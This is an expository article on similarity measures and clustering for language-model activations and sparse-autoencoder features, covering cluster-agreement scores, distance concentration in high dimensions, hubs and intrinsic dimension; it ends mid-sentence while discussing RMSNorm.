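# Similarity measures and clustering on high-dimensional neural activations

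## What is clustered, and how two groupings are compared

Cluster analysis divides a set of objects into groups so that objects in the same group resemble each other, in some stated sense, more than they resemble objects in other groups. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks work internally, use it to look for the concepts a network relies on. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers at each layer, called an *activation*. These numbers have no labels to explain what they represent. Researchers group activations, or things derived from them, hoping that the members of a group will share something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a language.

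### Activations, neurons and features

Activations are the simplest items to cluster. Running a model over $N$ tokens and recording the $n$ activation values at one layer for each token gives an $N \times n$ matrix. Each row is a point, and a cluster is a set of tokens, each in its context, that the model represents similarly at that layer.

When the same matrix is transposed, the items to be clustered are neurons. Each neuron is one of the $n$ coordinates, and its row holds $N$ values, one per input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a typical neuron in a language model encodes many concepts at once. A method that puts every item in exactly one group suits such neurons poorly, because a neuron that encodes two concepts may belong in two groups.

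That difficulty is a large part of why researchers turned to the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Two equations define it. The encoder reads an activation $x$ and computes a strength for each of $m$ features,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths,

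$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x)\, d_j .$$

The vector $d_j$ is the *decoder direction* of feature $j$, the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training lowers the error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping most strengths at zero, either through a penalty on the strengths or through a TopK rule that keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty that multiplies each strength by the length of its decoder vector. Without that factor, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every $f_j$ and lengthening every $d_j$ in proportion, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The length of a decoder vector is therefore arbitrary, so researchers usually rescale it to 1 and compare only directions.

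Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so a clustering of the features may miss up to 35% of that variance.

A feature can therefore be described by its direction, which stays fixed once training ends, or by its firing record, which lists its strengths over whatever inputs the researcher ran. Each description gives its own data matrix.

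| Item | What one row holds | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | the layer's values for one token | $N \times n$ |
| Neuron | one neuron's values over all tokens | $n \times N$ |
| Feature, by direction | its decoder direction | $m \times n$ |
| Feature, by firing | its strengths over all tokens | $m \times N$ |

The last two rows of the table describe the same $m$ features, but they may disagree about which features are alike. The encoder and the selection rule determine when a feature fires, while the decoder determines the vector it adds to the reconstruction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that an SAE may learn a correct decoder direction in training while TopK almost never selects the matching encoder entry. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that neither description constrains the other.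 Even when the reconstruction is exact, two features can share a direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and fire in exact proportion. In the first case, one feature might fire on English text and another on French, with both adding the same vector.

Researchers disagree about whether to compare features by their directions or by when they fire. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares directions, because this takes less computation and the direction captures the feature's effect on the reconstruction. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) argues that a feature's identity lies in the tokens on which it fires. However, co-occurrence measures cannot compare features that never fire in the sample. In the largest of Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, roughly 65% of the 34 million features did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A researcher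 can still cluster those features by the angles between their directions.

There are several reasons to group features, even though each is already supposed to represent something. A group may be easier to name as one concept than its members are individually. A group may also jointly encode a quantity that needs more than one dimension. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for such groups by clustering decoder directions and keeping the clusters that span at least three dimensions. Finally, a group may be one feature that the SAE learned several times, in which case the researcher will want to merge the copies.

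### Three choices behind every clustering

Any clustering involves a choice of preprocessing, a choice of similarity measure and a choice of grouping rule.

Preprocessing is any change made to the activations before they are compared. Some steps don't affect the comparison. Templeton and colleagues multiply all activations by one constant to fix their average squared length, which leaves every angle and every ratio of distances unchanged. Other steps can change the clusters substantially. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) took pairs of words, subtracted one word's activation from the other's, and clustered the differences, hoping that each cluster would hold one relation, such as country to capital. In the earliest layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, the largest source of variation among the differences was word length, which is irrelevant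 to such relations. The clusters became much tighter once they projected out such directions using linear discriminant analysis. This method keeps the directions that best separate groups the researcher has already labelled, so some of that tightness comes from the labels.

The similarity measure defines how alike two items are. It may be a distance, an angle or a count of how often two features fire together. Preprocessing can have the same effect as changing the measure. Li and colleagues note, for example, that dividing each difference vector by its length before clustering amounts to replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity.

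The grouping rule is the algorithm that turns similarities into groups, such as k-means or spectral clustering. The choice of measure can limit the choice of rule. The clustering methods in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, all accept an items-by-measurements matrix, but only a few, including spectral clustering, also accept a precomputed items-by-items matrix. Clustering by co-occurrence requires the second kind of input.

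Comparisons are hard to interpret when two of the choices change at once. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports clusters of decoder directions from two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, and measures how many dimensions each cluster needs to capture 80% of its variance. The median cluster had 2.18 features per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B, which suggests redundancy in both. But the GPT-2 clusters came from spectral clustering, and the Mistral-7B clusters came from linking every pair of directions with a cosine of at least 0.5, so the difference could reflect the models or just the clustering methods.

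### Scoring one grouping: the silhouette

The *silhouette score*, which Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced, measures how well separated the groups are. For one item, let $a$ be its mean distance to the other members of its own group, and let $b$ be its mean distance to the members of the nearest other group. The item's silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)} .$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, the value is 0.6. A value near 1 means the item is well inside its group, and a negative value means it is closer to a different one. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all items. By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.7 is strong, above 0.5 reasonable and above 0.25 weak, though these thresholds are hard to reach in many dimensions because distances tend to be similar.

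The silhouette is computed from only the groups and a distance measure. Compact, rounded groups under that measure score higher, so a grouping made with one measure may score poorly under another. A positive value does not prove that the data has structure. K-means will divide even a featureless cloud of points into groups, and these usually score above zero because each point lies closer to its own group than to the others.

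### Comparing two groupings: the adjusted Rand index

Researchers often have two groupings of the same items, say one by direction and one by firing, and want to know how much the groupings agree. Cluster labels are arbitrary (group 1 in one run may be group 5 in the next), so the usual scores avoid matching labels. The Rand index is the share of item pairs that are either together in both groupings or apart in both.

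For example, six items could be grouped as {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or as {1,2}, {3,4,5,6}. Only item 3 changes groups. The six items make 15 pairs.

| | Together in second | Apart in second | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Together in first | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Apart in first | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The pairs 1–2, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6 are together in both groupings. Item 3 shares a cluster with 1 and 2 only in the first grouping, which makes two pairs, and with 4, 5 and 6 only in the second, which makes three. The other six pairs are separated in both. The groupings therefore agree on $4 + 6 = 10$ of the 15 pairs, and the Rand index is $10/15 \approx 0.67$.

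That sounds like decent agreement until one asks what two unrelated groupings would get. Keep the group sizes as they are and shuffle the items at random. A given pair lands together in the first grouping with probability 6/15 and in the second with probability 7/15, so the expected Rand index is

$$\frac{6}{15}\cdot\frac{7}{15} + \frac{9}{15}\cdot\frac{8}{15} = \frac{114}{225} \approx 0.51 .$$

The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) measures how much of the distance from this chance level to perfect agreement the groupings actually cover:

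$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - E[\text{RI}]}{1 - E[\text{RI}]} = \frac{0.667 - 0.507}{1 - 0.507} \approx 0.32 .$$

Identical groupings score 1, unrelated ones score 0 on average, and groupings that agree less than chance would predict score below 0.

The correction matters far more at the scale of an SAE. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, note that as the number of items grows, pairs that both groupings keep apart come to dominate the Rand index. With 16,000 features in 100 equal groups, two unrelated groupings would agree on about 98% of pairs, nearly all of them pairs that both keep apart, so an uncorrected Rand index of 0.98 would not be evidence that the groupings are related.

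The ARI also depends on how "chance" is defined. The usual version holds the group sizes fixed and shuffles the members. Gates and Ahn point out that k-means fixes only the number of groups, while their sizes vary considerably from run to run, and they derive baselines for other kinds of randomness. For the six items, the ARI barely changes, to 0.33, if the baseline draws at random from all ways to form two groups, but it falls to 0.13 if the baseline draws from all possible groupings, with any number of groups. Gates and Ahn found that the choice of baseline can change which pairs of groupings look most similar, so an ARI is easiest to interpret when its baseline resembles the way the groupings were produced.

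### Adjusted mutual information

The second common score uses information theory. The entropy of a grouping $U$ with group sizes $a_i$ is $H(U) = -\sum_i \frac{a_i}{N} \ln \frac{a_i}{N}$, where $N$ is now the number of items. It measures the uncertainty about which group a randomly chosen item belongs to. The mutual information of two groupings, $MI(U,V) = H(U) + H(V) - H(U,V)$, is how much knowing an item's group in one reduces the uncertainty about its group in the other. Here $H(U,V)$ is the entropy of the grouping that puts two items together only when both $U$ and $V$ do.

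Raw mutual information rises with the number of groups. *FastAMI* (2023) gives the extreme case: if both groupings put every item in a group of its own, mutual information takes its largest possible value, $\ln N$, although neither has grouped anything. *Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) applies the same repair as the ARI,

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{MI - E[MI]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(U) + H(V)\big) - E[MI]} ,$$

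again with the expectation taken over shuffles. (Some versions put a different upper bound in the denominator, so AMI values from different software may not match exactly.) For the six items it comes to 0.36, close to the ARI.

The ARI and AMI can diverge on larger data with more uneven group sizes. Romano, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) showed in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* that both belong to one family of scores with a single adjustable exponent. They therefore recommend the ARI when the reference grouping has large groups of equal size, and the AMI when its group sizes are uneven and some groups are small.

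### Readable, better than chance, repeatable

Researchers sometimes call a grouping "real", and the word can cover three separate claims.

One way to judge a grouping is by whether people can interpret it. Li and colleagues sorted the features of a Gemma-2-2b SAE into three groups by how often they fire in the same stretch of text, then ran 10,000 documents through the model. One group was most active on code and mathematics, another on chat and parliamentary debate, and the third on scientific papers. Peng and colleagues describe a more formal test for single features, which could also be run on groups. A language model writes a description of the feature based on texts where it is strong and texts where it is weak. A language model then labels other texts using that description, and the test checks whether the labels track the feature's actual values.

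A claim that the grouping beats chance needs a *null baseline*, the result of the same procedure on shuffled or random data. Li and colleagues compared their co-occurrence groups with groups made from decoder directions, and the AMI exceeded its value under shuffled labels by 954 standard deviations. They conclude that the groups are "real and not a statistical fluke". The test does rule out a fluke, but the number of standard deviations grows with the number of features, so even a small AMI can be hundreds of standard deviations above zero. Conversely, the ARI of 0.32 for the six items looks fairly high, but 40% of all shuffles agree with the first grouping exactly as well as the real second grouping does. A paper should therefore give both the strength of the agreement and how surely it exceeds chance.

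Neither of Li and colleagues' tests checks the remaining claim, that the grouping reappears, because neither repeats the clustering or retrains the SAE. The easiest check is to rerun the algorithm from a new random start and compute the ARI or AMI between the two results. A harder one is to recompute the firing records on fresh text. The hardest is to train a new SAE. ARI and AMI can't be applied directly in that case, because they need two groupings of the same items. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points do not learn the same list of features. The researcher must first match the features in one dictionary to those in the other, which again requires a similarity measure.

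## What high dimension does to distances

A language model's activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and distances in that many dimensions often behave differently than they do in two or three. As the number of dimensions grows, the distances between random points tend to differ less and less relative to their size. Statisticians call this *distance concentration*. A point's nearest neighbour can then be barely closer than its farthest, yet clusters in the same data may still be easy to find.

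### The theorem on nearest and farthest neighbours

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, studied database searches that look for the stored point closest to a query. Let $d$ be the number of coordinates (the $n$ of an $N \times n$ activation matrix), and let $R_d$ be the distance from the query to a random data point. Their theorem has one main condition, which is that for some fixed power $p > 0$,

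$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R_d^{\,p})}{\big(E[R_d^{\,p}]\big)^2} \to 0 \quad \text{as } d \to \infty .$$

This ratio is the *relative variance* of the distance. If it goes to zero, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the farthest of the $N$ points is at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times as far away as the nearest, with probability approaching 1.

To prove this, we divide each $R_d^{\,p}$ by its mean. The result has mean 1 and, by the condition, a variance that shrinks to zero, so it gets close to 1 with high probability. Since $N$ is fixed, the smallest and largest of the $N$ values also get close to 1, and so does their ratio. The argument works even if $R_d$ is not a Euclidean distance. It assumes that $N$ stays fixed while $d$ grows, so a large enough sample can still contain close neighbours.

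Beyer and colleagues simulated a million uniformly distributed points. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. In 20 dimensions, it was only four times as far.

The coordinates don't need to be independent for this to happen. In another of their examples, each coordinate contains half of the previous one plus fresh noise, so all the coordinates are correlated. The contrast between near and far still shrinks almost as fast as with independent coordinates. But if each point's coordinates are all equal, the points lie on a diagonal line, and adding coordinates doesn't change the contrast.

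### Distances and cosines in a Gaussian cloud

The size of the effect is easy to work out for two points $x$ and $y$ whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. Each difference $x_i - y_i$ is Gaussian with variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Summing over $d$ coordinates gives

$$E\|x-y\|^2 = 2d, \qquad \mathrm{sd}\,\|x-y\|^2 = \sqrt{8d}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2d} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}} .$$

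The last quantity is the relative spread of the squared distance. The distance has a mean of about $\sqrt{2d}$ and a standard deviation of about 1 in any dimension. So as the dimension increases, distances grow, but the differences between them stay about the same size.

Cosine similarity behaves in much the same way. If we rotate the space so that one of two random directions lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates sum to 1 and have equal averages by symmetry, so each averages $1/d$. The cosine also has mean 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

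| | $d = 768$ | $d = 4{,}096$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical distance, $\sqrt{2d}$ | 39.2 | 90.5 |
| Relative spread of squared distance, $\sqrt{2/d}$ | 5.1% | 2.2% |
| Standard deviation of the cosine, $1/\sqrt{d}$ | 0.036 | 0.016 |

Among 100,000 Gaussian points in 4,096 dimensions, a typical query's nearest neighbour would be about 87 away and its farthest about 94.

Distances still concentrate when every vector is rescaled to length 1. The squared distance between unit vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, and its relative spread for random directions is $1/\sqrt{d}$. But because random cosines vary so little, even a moderate cosine is informative. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above the mean for random directions.

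### Fractional norms

One proposed remedy is to change the distance. The family of $p$-norms measures the distance between $x$ and $y$ as

$$\|x-y\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i - y_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

which is Euclidean distance at $p = 2$ and Manhattan distance at $p = 1$. Values of $p$ below 1 give *fractional norms*, which reduce the influence of the largest coordinate differences. They violate the triangle inequality, so algorithms that rely on it cannot use them.

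Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, argued that small values of $p$ preserve more contrast. For uniformly distributed points they showed that the relative contrast, meaning the gap between the farthest and nearest distance divided by the nearest, is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2p+1}} .$$

Contrast falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$ for every $p$, and the choice of $p$ changes only the constant. Lowering $p$ from 2 to near 0 raises the constant by a factor of at most $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, and a fivefold increase in dimension cancels that gain.

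Even this gain comes from the outer exponent $1/p$. Without it, the relative spread of the sums $\sum_i |x_i|^p$ for uniform data is proportional to $p/\sqrt{2p+1}$, which is smaller for small $p$. The exponent then multiplies the relative differences by $1/p$, but it doesn't change which point is nearest, because raising positive numbers to a fixed positive power preserves their order. Relative contrast is therefore a questionable way to choose between distance measures, since a transformation that leaves every neighbour list unchanged can raise or lower it.

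Aggarwal and colleagues also reported practical gains. On six synthetic clusters in 20 dimensions, k-means assigned about 99% of points correctly with $p = 0.3$ and 89% with Euclidean distance. But in a Euclidean result they break down by cluster, one centre covers two clusters while two other centres share a third. K-means often gets stuck this way after an unlucky choice of starting centres, so the gap may have little to do with the norm. Their results on real data are stronger evidence. On Musk, a data set of molecules with 166 measurements each, the nearest neighbours matched the class of the query 998 times with $p = 0.1$ and 405 times with Euclidean distance.

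A broader test did not confirm the advantage. Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality*, ran an 11-nearest-neighbour classifier on 37 two-class problems. Smaller values of $p$ gave more contrast but not better classification, and the differences in performance between $p = 2$, 1 and 0.5 were not statistically significant.

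In *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025) proved that $p$-norms concentrate for a broad class of distributions with independent coordinates, including the uniform and the Gaussian. The chance that a vector's $p$-norm differs from its typical value by more than a given percentage falls exponentially with dimension. The rate has a lower limit that does not depend on $p$, so no choice of $p$ avoids concentration for these distributions. The proof requires that coordinates are not too likely to be near zero. For some distributions that violate this condition, a small enough $p$ does prevent concentration.

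That exception may matter for sparse autoencoders, whose feature strengths are mostly exactly zero. As $p$ approaches 0, the sum inside the norm approaches a count of the features on which two tokens differ, and the outer exponent turns small differences in that count into large differences in distance. A researcher could instead compare tokens using the count itself.

### Data whose distances stay spread out

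Beyer and colleagues proved that contrast disappears if the relative variance goes to zero as dimensions are added. *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful* (Durrant and Kabán, 2009) proves the converse, provided the sample is large enough for the average distance to fall between the smallest and the largest. So if the relative variance stays above zero as dimensions are added, the distances stay spread out.

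They then looked for realistic data of this kind. In their model, a few hidden factors influence the observed coordinates, and each coordinate also has its own independent noise. With a single factor $y$,

$$x_i = a_i\, y + \delta_i .$$

The same $y$ enters many coordinates, so its effect on the squared length of $x$ accumulates, while the separate noise terms average out. Suppose $y$ is uniform between 0 and 2, the noise has variance 1, and every $a_i$ is 1. Their formula gives a relative variance of 0.26 in the limit of many dimensions, so the standard deviation of the squared length is about 51% of its mean. If $y$ enters only one coordinate in a hundred, the standard deviation is about 1.2% of the mean. Distances stay spread out if the number of coordinates with shared structure grows in proportion to the total.

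For a single Gaussian cloud with correlated coordinates, the calculation from the independent case still works. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ be the variances along the cloud's principal axes. The relative spread of the squared distance between two points is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{d_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ equals $d$ when all the variances are equal and approaches 1 when a single axis dominates. Convergence to the theorem's limit can be slow when $d_{\text{eff}}$ grows much more slowly than $d$. One of Beyer and colleagues' examples has independent coordinates with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It satisfies their condition, so contrast vanishes as $d$ grows, but at $d = 4{,}096$ the effective dimension is only 48 and squared distances still vary by about 20%.

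Durrant and Kabán compared real data sets with thousands of dimensions and found that distances between gene-expression profiles were far more concentrated than distances between text documents. In the most concentrated set, which had 9,857 measurements per sample, the squared distances from any sample to half of the others were at most 1.67 times the squared distance to its nearest neighbour. They suggest that this partly explains why gene data are harder to classify. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the gene sets had between 25 and 72 samples while one of the text sets had 1,740 documents, and nearest neighbours get closer as a sample grows, whatever the geometry.

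### Why clusters can survive

A researcher can still tell two clusters apart when the distances within each one are concentrated. For example, two Gaussian clusters in 4,096 dimensions might each have variance 1 in every direction, with means a distance $\Delta = 13.5$ apart. Two points from the same cluster then have a squared distance of 8,192 on average, with a standard deviation of 181. For two points from different clusters, the average is higher by $\Delta^2 \approx 182$, which is only about one standard deviation, so a single distance is weak evidence about whether two points belong to the same cluster.

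However, each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 along the line joining the two means, so the means are 13.5 standard deviations apart. A cut halfway between them would misplace fewer than one point in ten billion. The other 4,095 directions contain no information about the clusters, but they contribute nearly all the noise in a pairwise distance.

Methods that pool many points can remove this noise. Suppose a researcher has good estimates of the two cluster means and assigns each point to the nearer one. The point's deviations in the 4,095 uninformative directions add the same amount to both squared distances, so they cancel, and the comparison depends only on the point's position along the line joining the means.

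The line can be found without knowing the means. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which the data vary most. With clusters of equal size, the variance along the joining line is $1 + \Delta^2/4$, against 1 in every other direction. In a finite sample, noise alone also makes some directions look more variable than others. With $N = 100{,}000$ points in 4,096 dimensions, the largest variance from pure noise is about 1.45. A standard result in random-matrix theory is that the leading component begins to line up with the true direction once

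$$\frac{\Delta^2}{4} > \sqrt{\frac{d}{N}},$$

which here means $\Delta$ above 0.9. PCA can therefore detect two clusters that are far too close together for pairwise distances to show any difference.

A method can detect the direction that separates two clusters and still assign many points to the wrong one. At $\Delta = 0.9$, a halfway cut along the exact direction would misassign about a third of the points. At $\Delta = 2$, the leading component has a cosine of about 0.96 with the true direction, but about one point in six would still be misassigned. More data improves the estimate of the direction but does not reduce the overlap between the clusters.

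The calculation also assumes that nothing else in the data varies more than the clusters do. In real activations, the largest variance may come from something irrelevant, such as word length, which dominated Li and colleagues' difference vectors.

### Neighbour rankings

Rankings of neighbours can be more reliable than the distances they are based on. In the example with $\Delta = 13.5$, a random point from the query's own cluster is closer than a random point from the other cluster about 79% of the time. But a neighbour list contains only the closest points, and with 5,000 points in each cluster, about 98% of the ten nearest neighbours would come from the query's own cluster. The percentage is higher because a shift of one standard deviation makes a large difference in the tail of a distribution.

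This advantage shrinks when the clusters are closer together. At $\Delta = 5$ the share falls to about 63%, although a cut halfway along the line between the clusters would still assign more than 99% of points correctly.

*Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Houle, Kriegel and colleagues, 2010) tested rankings on synthetic data with 10,000 points in 100 clusters and between 10 and 640 dimensions. Contrast fell with dimension in every data set, but ranking quality did not always fall. When every coordinate helped distinguish the clusters, adding dimensions made them easier to separate. When only ten coordinates helped and the rest were noise, ranking quality at 640 dimensions was below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Houle and colleagues conclude that the number of relevant coordinates matters more than the total number.

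They also tested a similarity measure built from rankings. Let $\mathrm{NN}_s(x)$ be the set of the $s$ nearest neighbours of $x$ under some ordinary measure, such as Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. The *shared-neighbour similarity* of $x$ and $y$ is

$$\frac{|\mathrm{NN}_s(x) \cap \mathrm{NN}_s(y)|}{s} .$$

If two tokens each have 100 nearest neighbours and share 60 of them, their similarity is 0.6. Like a cluster mean, this measure combines evidence from many points, so a chance error in one distance changes at most a few entries in a neighbour list.

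Shared-neighbour similarity usually ranked points better than the distance it was computed from, on both synthetic data and images of handwritten digits. It worked best when $s$ was close to the cluster size on the synthetic data, and somewhat larger on the real data. It gave almost no benefit on a collection of object photographs that ordinary distance already separated well. It cannot recover clusters that are missing from the original rankings. An interpretability researcher usually doesn't know the cluster sizes in advance, so it makes sense to try several values of $s$ and see whether the groups change.

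### Hubs

In high dimensions, a few points, called *hubs*, appear in a very large number of neighbour lists, while many others appear in almost none.

The Gaussian cloud shows where hubs come from. For a query $q$ and a data point $x$,

$$\|q-x\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|x\|^2 - 2\,q\cdot x .$$

The term $\|q\|^2$ is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. The inner product $q \cdot x$ changes with the query, but $\|x\|^2$ depends only on the data point, so a point with a small value is closer to every query. This term accounts for a third of the variation in squared distance from a given query.

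High dimension has a large effect on neighbour lists. In a cloud of 10,000 points where each point lists its ten nearest neighbours, points appear in ten lists on average. A point whose squared length is three standard deviations below average would appear in about 480, while a point of average length would typically appear in fewer than one. The cloud has no clusters, and the hubs appear in so many lists only because they lie slightly closer to the centre.

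In interpretability work, a token or feature may appear related to hundreds of others just because of its position. If a clustering method links each item to its nearest neighbours, such a hub can join unrelated groups.

Hubs also raise the baseline for shared-neighbour similarity. If the neighbour lists in this cloud were random, two points with 100 neighbours each would share one on average. They actually share between six and seven, because the same hubs appear in many lists. The null baseline should therefore come from random points with a similar geometry rather than from shuffled lists.

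Hubs are easy to detect by counting how many nearest-neighbour lists each item appears in. In the Gaussian cloud, rescaling every vector to the same length removes the cause of hubs, since $\|x\|^2$ is then constant. Rescaling is less reliable when the data are not centred on the origin, because points close to the average direction can still become hubs under cosine similarity.

### Intrinsic dimension

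So far $d$ has been the number of coordinates, but data often fill much less of the space than $d$ suggests. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to describe where the data lie. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball sits in three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

The TwoNN estimator estimates intrinsic dimension using only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Doimo (2022) describes and extends it in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*.

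1. For each point, measure the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to its second nearest, and compute the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$.
2. Assume that the data are spread evenly over the small region around each point. In $d_{\text{int}}$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power $d_{\text{int}}$. The chance that the nearest neighbour lies within a fraction $1/t$ of the distance $r_2$ is therefore $t^{-d_{\text{int}}}$, which means that $P(\mu > t) = t^{-d_{\text{int}}}$.
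3. Choose the $d_{\text{int}}$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. For $N$ points this is
$$\hat d_{\text{int}} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i} .$$

If the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first, so that $\ln \mu$ averages 0.05, the estimated dimension is 20. The estimator can use concentration to measure dimension because the ratios get closer to 1 as the data fill more dimensions.

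Noise can make the estimate too high. If the data lie near a thin sheet, the closest neighbours may be separated mostly by noise, which spreads in every direction. Doimo's extension, Gride, compares more distant neighbours, such as the 16th and the 32nd, to find a range over which the estimate stops changing. Sparse sampling causes the opposite error. The number of points needed to fill a region grows exponentially with its dimension, so neighbour-based estimators tend to underestimate high dimensions.

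### Do language-model activations concentrate?

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra et al., 2024) used Gride to estimate the intrinsic dimension of activations in Llama-3-8B, which have 4,096 coordinates. The activations were recorded at the last token of each prompt, for 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The intrinsic dimension was about 2.5 after the first attention block and peaked around layer 16, in the middle of the network. The peak was 14 when the prompt contained only the question, 16.5 when it also contained five solved examples, and 21 after fine-tuning. These estimates cover one token position on one kind of task, and activations from ordinary text may well have a higher intrinsic dimension.

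Distances can concentrate even when the intrinsic dimension is low, because intrinsic dimension describes the data close to each point, while concentration concerns distances across the whole data set. An intrinsic dimension of 14 therefore does not guarantee the 38% relative spread of a 14-dimensional Gaussian cloud. For example, a closed curve with the 4,096 coordinates $\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t$ and so on has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the squared distances between random points on it vary by only 1.6% of their mean, because the curve keeps turning into new directions. With enough samples along the curve, the nearest neighbours are still meaningful, but the larger distances are almost all the same.

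Durrant and Kabán found no concentration of distances in simulated data with hundreds of hidden factors. They drew every factor's coefficients from between 0 and 3, so each factor moved all the coordinates in the same direction. About three quarters of the variance due to the factors therefore lay along a single direction, which kept the effective dimension low.

The theorem's condition concerns a limit as the dimension grows, so it cannot strictly hold or fail for a single model, whose layers have fixed widths. A researcher can instead measure the relative spread at a layer's width by drawing random pairs of activations, computing their squared distances, and dividing the standard deviation by the mean. At 4,096 dimensions, a result near 2% would match an evenly spread Gaussian cloud. More generally, a result of $s$ matches the concentration of such a cloud in $2/s^2$ dimensions. Beyer and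 colleagues used colour histograms of images, Durrant and Kabán used documents and gene expression, and Houle and colleagues used digits and photographs, so these classic studies do not provide this measurement for language models.

Some indirect evidence suggests that distances between activations remain useful. Doimo, Serra and colleagues also clustered the activations by looking for regions of high density, which they estimated from neighbour distances, so the method could not have worked if distances had concentrated completely. With five solved examples in the prompt, the clusters in an early layer of Llama-3-8B matched the 57 subjects with an ARI of 0.82, and 75 of the 77 clusters had more than 80% of their points from one subject.

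However, that score probably overstates how well the model groups subjects on its own. The researchers took the solved examples from a pool with only five per subject, so the five-example prompts for a subject probably all contained the same examples. That shared text alone would make their activations similar. Without examples, the ARI stayed below 0.27.

A large relative spread does not guarantee that distances reflect meaning either. If a few coordinates have much larger values than the rest, they can keep the distances well spread out in any number of dimensions, but the distances will then depend mostly on differences in those coordinates.

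## Euclidean distance and cosine similarity on raw activations

For two activations $x$ and $y$ with $d$ coordinates, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity are

$$\|x-y\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i-y_i)^2}, \qquad \cos(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|} .$$

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity both add up contributions from every coordinate, so one coordinate with very large values can outweigh hundreds of others. Many language models have such coordinates. Researchers can correct for them in several ways, but most of these can also hide real clusters.

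### How the two measures are related

Expanding the squared distance gives the exact relation:

$$\|x-y\|^2 = \big(\|x\|-\|y\|\big)^2 + 2\,\|x\|\,\|y\|\,\big(1-\cos(x,y)\big) .$$

For unit vectors the first term is zero, so the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos(x,y)$, as in the previous section. A smaller distance always means a larger cosine, so both measures give every point the same nearest neighbours.

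Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can rank the same pairs of raw activations in opposite orders. Suppose $x$ has length 100, $y$ points in the same direction with length 10, and $z$ also has length 10 but is perpendicular to both. The cosine similarity of $y$ is 1 with $x$ and 0 with $z$, yet $y$ is at a Euclidean distance of 90 from $x$ and only about 14 from $z$.

Multiplying an activation by a positive number changes its Euclidean distances to other activations but not its cosine similarities with them. Adding the same vector to every activation preserves the distances but can change all the cosines, because a cosine describes an angle at the origin.

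### Whether length carries information

One argument for cosine comes from the architecture of current language models. Researchers usually cluster activations from the *residual stream*, the running vector to which each attention or feed-forward block adds its output. Most recent models normalise this vector before passing it into a block, typically with RMSNorm:

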